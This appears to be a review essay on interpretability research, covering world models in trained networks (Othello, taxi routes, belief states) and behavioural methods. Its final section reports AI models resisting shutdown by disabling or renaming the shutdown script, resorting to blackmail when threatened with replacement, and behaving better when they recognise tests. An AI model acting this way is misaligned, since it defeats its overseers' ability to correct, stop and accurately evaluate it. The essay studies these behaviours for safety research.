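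*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found the same tanh curve in groups of 20 to 500, but β stayed level or rose slightly with group size instead of declining. The evidence therefore supports the form of the law better than the critical sizes derived from it.

Average opinion is enough in these experiments partly because every agent receives the whole list. Itkin argues that a model based on the average gets more accurate as the group grows if all the agents respond to the same information. If they respond only to their neighbours or their own community, the error may not shrink. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents that talked across a network converged, but a standard model in which each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' opinions predicted the wrong final value.

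The average can also fail when the agents differ. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) put 12 agents running a larger model together with 12 running a smaller one from the same family. Each set started with a different label, and the group had to agree on one. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's label. A law that contained only the average would, by symmetry, make either label equally likely to win from an even split. To predict the result, an observer also has to know which model's agents hold which label. The explanation can still be behavioural, because the observer can keep a separate average for each model's agents and measure how far each set moves towards the other's label.

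### A balance law for an agent's changes of state

The most ambitious claim of this kind concerns a single agent. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, treat an agent as moving between states, where a state is everything it retains from one step to the next. If P(g|f) is the probability of moving from state f to state g, they propose that

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

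where π(f) is the share of time the agent spends in f in the long run. Physicists call this detailed balance. It means that moves from f to g are as frequent overall as moves from g to f, so the agent has no tendency to go round in circles. It also means that one can draw a landscape, as for the fingers, in which each state has a height V and

ln[ P(g|f) / P(f|g) ] = V(f) − V(g)

The agent tends to move downhill.

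Testing the law does not require knowing the heights. On a round trip from A to B to C and back to A, the heights cancel, so the product of the three probabilities must equal the product for the same trip in reverse. Suppose the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and back with 0.1, and from B to C with 0.2 and back with 0.1. Then the move from A to C must be six times as probable as the move from C to A.

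In the experiment, a language model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce another with the same total. After "WIZARDS" it might give "BUZZY". Three models each did this 20,000 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, but GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a proper test. Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words with moves between every pair, and the two products agreed within the margin of error.

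They then studied an agent that proposes mathematical formulas to fit data, using several language models and prompts. Over 50,228 moves, the logarithms of the probability ratios correlated at 0.92 with the differences in fitted height. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because they fitted a separate height for each of 7,484 states to the same moves. The round trips are the better test, but a round trip counts only if the agent made every move in both directions. This excludes one-way moves, which would break the law most clearly.

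The law can also hold simply because a model ignores the word it receives. If the model draws each word g with a fixed probability q(g), then q(f)q(g) equals q(g)q(f), and detailed balance holds exactly. The "landscape" then shows only how probable each word is. An agent told to give the next suitable word in alphabetical order, returning to the first word after the last, would violate the law completely. Researchers could therefore learn more from the law by changing the instructions and finding out when it fails.

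Song and colleagues suggest that language models may generate text by implicitly learning such landscapes rather than sets of rules. Their measurements do not support this suggestion, because a landscape summarises the probabilities of an agent's moves, and different kinds of network could produce the same probabilities. The network could follow rules, draw from a list of favourites, or compute a height for every state.

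## How strong is the evidence that trained networks use internal world models?

Researchers often look for internal world models in networks trained on board games, mazes and street maps, because they can calculate the true state of the world at every step and compare it with the network's activations. They usually claim that a network trained only to predict the next move builds an internal model of the board or the streets and uses it to choose moves.

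### What a successful probe leaves open

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed criteria for such claims in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They divide the network's computation into two parts. The first, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second, f₂, turns those activations into the output. Let W be the state of the world, α the process by which the network observes it, and φ a simple description of it, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, such as a linear probe, satisfies

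g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

Applying the probe to the activations gives the same result as describing the world directly. The probe must be simple because a complex enough one could work out the state of the world by itself from any activations that preserved the input.

Even simple probes can succeed for trivial reasons. For example, a robot's network might receive the robot's current distance from a wall and its distance a tenth of a second ago. The robot's speed towards the wall is ten times the difference between the two readings. A linear probe will find that speed in almost any layer that preserves both readings, even one with random weights. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it off the input. They consider it unsettled whether language models have learned geography in this sense. Linear probes find the locations of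 cities in the activations, but a rough map can also be recovered linearly from simple counts of which words occur together.

A result can also be trivial because of what the network was trained to output. A network trained to report whether a review is favourable will carry that information just before its output, however it works. A world model is "emergent", in their sense, if no equally simple function can read it off the output. The position estimate of the ForageWorld agents is not emergent in this sense, because their training required them to output it.

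The third condition is that changing the internal model must change some aspect of the output in the way the model predicts. This causal test is needed because a network may not use a model that a probe can read. In an early example, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found a neuron whose activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network generated favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network generated unfavourable text. The neuron explains only one aspect of the output, because it does not determine which character comes next.

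These criteria are fairly weak. The network must track the present state of the world, but it needn't be able to simulate what an action would do. The world model may also be "local", operating on only some kinds of input, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position on the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

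In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, with nothing to indicate that there was a board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network predicts legal moves with over 99 per cent accuracy.

Linear probes for the colour of each square got between a fifth and a quarter of the squares wrong, barely better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only about 2 per cent wrong. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out that some of this accuracy may come from the probe itself, because a probe with a hidden layer can compute as well as read. However, on the untrained network this probe did no better than the linear ones, so it was not working out the whole board by itself.

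The researchers then edited the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and let the network finish its computation. If the network used its representation of the board, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce.

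Boards that no game can reach matter most for the comparison with behaviour-level explanation. In an ordinary game, the moves determine the board, so anyone can calculate it from the input and treat it as a governing variable. A law relating OthelloGPT's output to the true board would predict its moves very well without any probe. But that law has never been tested on an unreachable board, because no input produces one. By changing the internal variable, the researchers changed the network's behaviour in a way that no list of legal moves could.

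### Mine and yours

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works after all if it is trained to detect discs belonging to the player about to move, instead of black discs. Its error fell below 10 per cent, and they could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations.

OthelloGPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both, so it is economical to describe the board from the mover's point of view. Getting from that description to colours requires two facts:

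| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| The mover's disc | black | white |
| The opponent's disc | white | black |

The first linear probes of OthelloGPT failed because they were looking for the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. The colour depends on whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the colour, because changing either one reverses the effect of the other. Later linear probes looked for whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, and they succeeded. This strengthens the case that OthelloGPT represents the board, since a linear probe can compute little by itself. The first probes' failure also weakens every negative result from a probe, including the failure to find a position in some of the foraging agents, because those probes may have been looking for the wrong variable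 too.

### A board computed by many small rules

In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues argued that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small pattern, such as a move on a particular square when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. If they are right, the network could represent the board accurately even though no part of it contains the general rule that trapped discs change colour.

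*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron in one layer to predict its activity from the board. Short trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Switching off the neurons associated with a pattern worsened predictions of legal moves about five to ten times as much in that pattern as in others.

This is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that later layers use the board representation, however the earlier layers computed it. But a network that relies on many small rules may lack the one it needs for a rare pattern, so it could fail in unfamiliar positions and can still score above 99 per cent on ordinary games.

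Chess models do have gaps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained models on random games and on high-quality ones, then searched for legal games after which a model would predict an illegal move, and found them for every model. By contrast, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that a network trained on Sudoku organises its record of the puzzle by row, column and box, the units to which Sudoku's rules apply. So some networks find the natural structure of a task, and the Othello result need not hold for all networks.

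### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues judged world models by their outputs alone. They trained transformers to predict the next move in taxi rides through Manhattan, with each ride written as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". Their most accurate model, trained on random walks, gave legal moves 99 per cent of the time.

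Many intersections allow the same moves, so a legal move is weak evidence that the model has a map. The researchers therefore applied Nerode's idea that two histories leading to the same state should allow the same continuations. They took pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether continuations the model generated after one route also had a reasonably high probability under the model after the other. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent when they compared only single next moves and 50 per cent with longer continuations.

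Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the model's rides. The map was tangled and included impossible streets. When a program forced the taxi away from its destination three-quarters of the time, the model's performance fell sharply. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true map.

The same methods gave different results for two Othello networks. The network trained on random games passed, and played almost perfectly even when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on championship games failed immediately after such replacements. The early probes had also decoded the board less accurately from the championship network, so the internal and behavioural evidence agreed in this case.

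### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk taxi model's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found a good map. They averaged the activations at each of about 4,500 intersections to get a characteristic pattern for each. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, picking the closest pattern correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 90 per cent of the time. Beckmann was not an obvious person to find such a map, since he had earlier argued in *Rejecting Cognitivism* against looking for symbols in networks.

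To test whether the model uses these patterns, they placed the taxi one move from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for its actual intersection and added the pattern for a second intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

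The evidence for streets is good but less complete. The researchers injected an intersection's pattern and then supplied a move. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. A linear probe found the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time.

How can a good map produce impossible routes? The model has only 1,600 numbers in which to store 4,516 patterns, so the patterns overlap. On average, the angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is about 48 degrees, and the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67. A full signal for one intersection is therefore also about two-thirds of a signal for another. When the true signal weakens and noise grows, a wrong intersection can become the most active. The median values for three kinds of error are:

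| | Strength of the true signal | Similarity of the wrong pattern to the right one | Share of legal moves in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Slip causing an illegal move | 244 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so confusing two of them usually does no harm, and the model can recover using its record of earlier positions. In more serious cases, the taxi makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. A street map compiled from thousands of rides accumulates these errors. Beckmann and colleagues found that 8.5 per cent of rides contain an illegal move. At that rate, about 850 of every 10,000 rides would imply at least one street that does not exist.

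The researchers also reinforced the correct position after every move. The share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for equivalent routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is strong evidence that losing track of the taxi's position causes many of the failures.

### Were the behavioural tests wrong?

Vafa and colleagues were too pessimistic about the random-walk model, but their tests hold up well across models. Beckmann and colleagues applied both the behavioural tests and their own internal measures to networks trained on three kinds of ride:

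| Training rides | Intersections reliably identified | Next intersections found by a probe | Rides with no illegal move | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The models that failed nearly every detour also had poor maps by the internal measures. Behaviour correctly distinguished them from the random-walk model, but could not show whether the random-walk model's remaining errors came from a bad map or from losing track of its position on a good one.

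The errors also depend on variables that an observer could measure from outside the network. They are especially common when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of the test. When the researchers kept the two routes the same but moved the destination further away and lengthened the continuations to match, the score for equivalent routes fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The activations still gave the right intersection after both routes in 99.8 per cent of cases. The equivalence test had therefore partly measured how hard the continuations were.

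Somebody who studied only the routes could in principle have discovered this dependence on distance and number of moves, but not that strengthening one internal signal repairs many of the errors. Good behaviour also would not have revealed which network had the best map. Smaller networks trained on random walks did better than the large one on the tests of behaviour, apparently because they lost their place less often, although the maps were about equally good.

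### Orbits without gravity

In a second test, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on up to 20 billion tokens of data from simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which a network that had discovered Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², should have learned easily. The forces it output were wrong, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

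The result is less surprising given that Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. An ellipse fitted to a planet's earlier positions predicts its later ones without reference to force, so training that rewards only correct positions does not particularly favour Newton's description over Kepler's.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that accurate prediction requires the world model a physicist would choose. It does not show that the network lacks a world model, because activations that contained the size and shape of each ellipse could count as one under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. As with the first Othello probes, the researchers may have looked for a variable that the network did not need.

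Changing the input could help to distinguish a network that has learned the force law from one that fits ellipses to earlier positions. Suppose an experimenter nudges a planet in mid-orbit. The network that has learned the force law could predict the new path almost at once from the new position and velocity, whereas the one that fits ellipses would predict wrongly until it had received enough of the new orbit to fit a new ellipse.

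### Tower of Hanoi

An accurate internal world model helps a system only if the system uses it. Lepori and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form representations from the contents of a prompt and then fail to use them when they are needed.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The puzzle clearly separates the ability to choose good moves from the ability to keep track of where the discs are, and a player can go wrong at either.

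*LEAD* (2026) counted these errors separately for language models that solve puzzles step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors were bad choices of move. In a puzzle about jumping checkers, most were errors in updating the position, often in long rows of identical checkers. The discs in the Tower of Hanoi each have their own number, which probably makes them easier to track. The Tower of Hanoi result is the reverse of what Song and Cai found in their agents, whose written records usually went wrong before their actions did.

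In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models still fell into loops, returning to positions they had already visited, even when connected to an environment that made the puzzle's state easier to track.

Newer results are better. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* reports that two open models, gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b, solved a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi about 95 per cent of the time when they used long written reasoning. But success at the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of planning, because a program can solve a tower of any height from the usual starting position without looking ahead. It moves the smallest disc on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only legal move with another disc in between. The correct direction depends on the number of discs.

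### Plans before actions

Sokoban is a better test. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck for good. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no component designed for planning. The network solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move. In difficult positions it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more computing steps before it pushed a box.

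This behaviour suggested planning but did not reveal the plan. Linear probes on the hidden state predicted the agent's future moves, and editing the hidden state along the probes' directions changed where the agent went. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified part of the mechanism. For each square, certain activations indicate the direction in which something will move, and the network's weights extend these into paths, forwards and backwards.

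An observer could also predict the agent's moves by running a copy of it. But from the plan, the observer can also learn what to change inside the agent to make it take another route through the same level. The agent's past behaviour can't reveal this, because the route can be changed while the warehouse and the history stay the same.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports similar evidence from a network that chooses chess moves without an explicit search. In chess puzzles, a simple probe of the network's activations could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Disrupting the activations at the square where a later move would land impaired the choice of the first move much more than disrupting those at most other squares. The network was therefore using information about the later move to choose the present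 one.

Mazes provide perhaps the clearest case in which changing a network's internal state does something that changing its input can't. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) identified internal features that represent the connections between squares. When the researchers activated these features to add connections, the networks changed their routes to match. This worked even with more connections than the networks had seen in training, although they failed when the same maze was described in the input. The internal edits show that at least part of the difficulty lay in reading the description. Someone who varied only the input would have concluded that the networks could not handle such mazes.

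Language models can also prepare words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the second line ended in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, the model usually wrote a line that led up to "green".

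The words in the middle of the line are the best evidence here, because the rhyme could not affect them if the model chose it only at the end. An observer hardly needs the internal features to predict the rhyme, though, and could instead let the model finish the line fifty times and count the endings. The observer could also change the ending by asking for a line about something green. The features explain why the earlier words depend on a word the model has not yet written, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

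In all these cases, the researchers chose a task in which looking ahead helps. That is a sensible place to search for planning, but the results don't show how much planning a large language model does when it produces ordinary output.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello, the moves determine the board. In many other sequences, the past gives only probabilities about the hidden state. Imagine a machine with two hidden states, A and B. It prints "x" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B, then stays in the same state with probability 0.8. If both states are equally likely at first and the machine prints "x", the probability that it was in A rises to 0.75. Allowing for the possible change of state, the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is

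0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

Such a set of probabilities is called a belief state. It contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on sequences from machines like this and found that linear probes could recover the belief states from their activations. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points often form an intricate fractal, whose shape the probes recovered. The paper also suggests why OthelloGPT contains a board, since the belief state for a game is the board itself.

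Some of this could be trivial in the way that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn about. If the probability of A is b, the machine prints "x" next with probability 0.3 + 0.6b. That probability determines b, so a network that outputs it correctly must contain the belief just before its output. The interesting cases are beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The transformers distinguished these beliefs too, although they were trained only to predict the next symbol.

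*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to pairs of artificial agents that respond to each other. A transformer learned to predict the record of both agents' actions. It could track the pair as a single system or keep a separate belief about each agent. If each agent has three internal states and one of them has two possible actions, a joint belief can need as many as 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 3 + (3 × 2) − 2 = 7.

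The transformers kept the beliefs separate. By the end of training, linear probes recovered them with R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different history. This moved the transformers' predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The edits worked less well for some other processes.

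This is among the most precise evidence that a network uses an internal variable, because the theory predicts both the variable's form and the effect of changing it. But the researchers built the processes themselves, so an outside observer who had the same record and knew the rules of the process could calculate every belief and predict the transformer's outputs almost perfectly without examining it. The observer would need to refer to the internal belief to predict the outputs only if somebody edited it.

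Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence can come from two agents in a feedback loop. Finding two separate beliefs in a network therefore shows that the network learned a compact way to describe the data, not that there were two agents in the world.

### Local rules and coherent models on one scale

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it possible that many networks combine a coherent world model with a collection of heuristics, although the dispute over Othello and Manhattan sometimes assumes that a network has only one or the other. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* proposes a spectrum from general world models to heuristics suited to a particular goal. A network trained on exploratory data used a simple heuristic for short sequences and a map for longer ones. Networks trained to reach goals learned a procedure that depended on the path they had taken.

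The taxi models fit this picture. Random walks cover streets that no efficient driver would take, and the network trained on them learned a usable map. Training on shortest paths gave much worse maps but still produced an internal representation of the direction to the destination, which is a useful heuristic when there are no forced detours. A single network can also move along the scale during training. The random-walk network that Beckmann and colleagues followed first grouped intersections by their legal moves, and only later distinguished the intersections within each group.

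Whether such grouping is a defect depends on what a world model is for. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) contrast models that mirror reality with models that serve as maps for action. A mirror should distinguish two different street corners, but a map for action can put them close together if the same moves are possible at both. Bosch and colleagues prefer the second view, on which a bat and a bee can have different models of the same meadow without either being mistaken. On that view, a network is not defective if its small rules cover everything it needs to do.

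The demands on a network can change. A driver who knows only the fastest route to work and a driver who knows the whole city will behave alike until that route is closed. In the detour test, the taxi network trained on shortest paths completed none of its rides, while the one trained on random walks completed 63 per cent.

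## What does interpretability gain and lose by studying behaviour instead of representations?

Researchers who examine a network trained on Othello or taxi rides know what to look for in its activations. People who worry about large language models ask vaguer questions, such as whether a model would stop people from switching it off. What a probe should detect to answer such a question is hard to know. Some interpretability researchers have gone back to changing a model's instructions and recording what it does.

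### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving maths problems on a simulated computer when they received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

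This could be a sign of something like a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested a duller explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. In their version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to receive each problem and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, a message said that the next run would shut the computer down, so obeying meant never submitting the answers. They counted the model as complying only if it ran the command again straight away. Each set-up ran for 1,000 episodes:

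| Set-up | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown message and say to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

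The model complied with 7 per cent of shutdowns, but the other 93 per cent were not all sabotage. Attempts to submit answers early, save results or read the shutdown script were common and also counted as failures to comply. Even after the advance warning, though, the model sometimes tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it.

Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts. Whenever it disobeyed the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work, which suggested what to change in the instructions. The researchers were on an interpretability team, but they never had to examine an activation, because written reasoning is an output.

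### What the clearer instruction ruled out

A strong drive for self-preservation should have appeared when the instructions said that the model would be wiped, but it didn't. With the same wording, neither o3 nor o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 episodes either. A weak preference for survival could still exist. A model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of episodes would have about a 5 per cent chance of never resisting in 1,000 episodes.

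The clearer instruction put the shutdown first, but it also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from correcting that misunderstanding.

Behavioural results can depend heavily on the exact wording and placement of an instruction. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade told models that the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", but this did not eliminate the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that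 the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Readers of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* raised a more basic objection in the comments. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish its task afterwards. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Gemini's reasoning about its unfinished maths problems is an example, and its compliance with the clear instruction may show only that obedience outweighed that reason. Nobody can write a clear instruction in advance for every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal.

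A co-author replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model resists shutdown only to complete a task in its prompt, a developer can put a constraint in the prompt too. A goal that the model carries from one task to the next would be much more worrying. The experiment supports this reply for one environment, but another commenter cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models still resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though they had no assigned goal to protect. A commenter also suggested a good further test in which the model gets the competing goal from training instead of from an instruction. If the clear instruction then stopped working, the prompt would no longer be enough to explain the resistance.

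### What the experiment could do without

Because they studied behaviour, Rajamanoharan and Nanda could run the same test on Gemini and o3, models from two different companies. Running a command means the same thing in both models. An activation pattern found in Gemini has no fixed counterpart in o3, which is a different network, and outsiders cannot inspect o3's activations anyway. Similarly, the law relating next-word probabilities to word frequency holds for three different architectures.

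They also did not need a theory of what makes an internal state mean something. Work on lie detection shows the difficulties this avoids. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and thought they were extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes generalised badly, and that a state is a belief only if it drives behaviour in the appropriate way. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to meet these objections.

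A behavioural definition of deception doesn't refer to internal representations. It could call a model deceptive if the model persistently gives misleading answers in situations where users predictably misunderstand them. But this would also cover a model that misleads people by mistake, and people want lie detectors precisely to tell lies from mistakes. On the standard philosophical view, deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, and Williams and colleagues note that it is highly controversial whether current models have intentions.

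Behavioural experiments also take little compute. Changing a sentence and running 1,000 more episodes requires no training, so researchers can try an explanation, discard it and try another within the same project.

### Prompting as an experimental method

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think that machine-learning researchers undervalue such work because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. Prompt engineering is the search for the wording that scores best on a task. Prompt science varies the wording to discover and confirm regularities in a model's output. The claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths problems is scientific because it could turn out to be false.

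An early study of GPT-4 suggested that the model had many new abilities. McCoy and colleagues then varied the tasks. One of their examples was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. It also did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. A program that applied the general rule would handle every shift equally well. The failures are therefore evidence against a general rule, and they suggest that performance depends on how often each shift occurs in the training text.

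Holtzman and Tan compare studying language models to studying an intelligent alien species, where we might learn more from playing cards than from dissection. Training has optimised models to interact through language, which also lets researchers describe a hypothesis loosely when they don't yet have a precise one. Holtzman and Tan also say that prompting reveals abilities nobody knew to look for, whereas mechanistic work has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. This undervalues mechanistic work, which has produced some surprises, including the discovery of internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

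A tiny change to a prompt can transform a model's output. Critics see this brittleness as a flaw, but Holtzman and Tan argue that it makes prompt science more powerful, even though it makes prompt engineering harder, because each sensitivity is a clue to what the model responds to. The shutdown study supports their argument, since a change of wording raised compliance from 7 to 100 per cent and revealed the cause. But the same sensitivity makes it risky to generalise from any one wording, as Palisade's results show.

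Holtzman and Tan take two claims too far. They say that difficulty in describing a task to a model is a powerful sign that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts involved. The maze-solving networks are a counterexample, because they could follow extra connections that researchers added to their internal maps but failed when the input described the same maze. Holtzman and Tan also say that language models are easier to study than people because models are not subject to observer effects, but by late 2025 there was good evidence that they are.

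### When a model recognises a test

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers then changed the model's activations using a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Adding or subtracting the vector as the model runs pushes the output towards one prompt or the other. The researchers made a vector for recognising tests from a single pair of prompts, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

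The model's true rate of misaligned behaviour when nobody is testing it could be higher or lower than the 8 per cent measured. It could be higher because the vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, or lower because steering can have side effects unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting other vectors of the same size would help, because if those also produced misaligned behaviour, the rise would be weak evidence about the effect of recognising tests.

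The clearest loss from studying behaviour alone is that a test can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests, if the models recognise the test. Researchers could try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, but this is very difficult and gets harder as models improve.

Sometimes a model's output shows that it has recognised a test. In the first version of the shutdown experiment, Gemini's written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the episodes where it failed to comply. With the advance warning, Gemini failed less often, but its reasoning considered this possibility in 89 per cent of the failures. The paper compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes that the announcement is another puzzle. Such text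 is useful evidence, but a model could recognise a test without writing about it.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The Sonnet 4.5 case was the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on a "proxy task", such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model or predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and builds something more complex only if these fail.

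The team gave several reasons. Models now do things that are worth explaining in their own right, such as recognising when they are being tested. Most existing techniques struggle with this sort of behaviour, which involves large models, complicated environments and long written reasoning. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had also been disappointing, in their own work and in other people's.

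The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. They judged the autoencoders mainly by how closely a few features could reproduce the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

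The team still works with models' internals, and regards its skill in doing so as one of its main advantages over other safety researchers, but it no longer requires an understanding of the whole mechanism. Steering Sonnet 4.5, for example, required access to its activations, but Anthropic's researchers found a vector that worked while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model.

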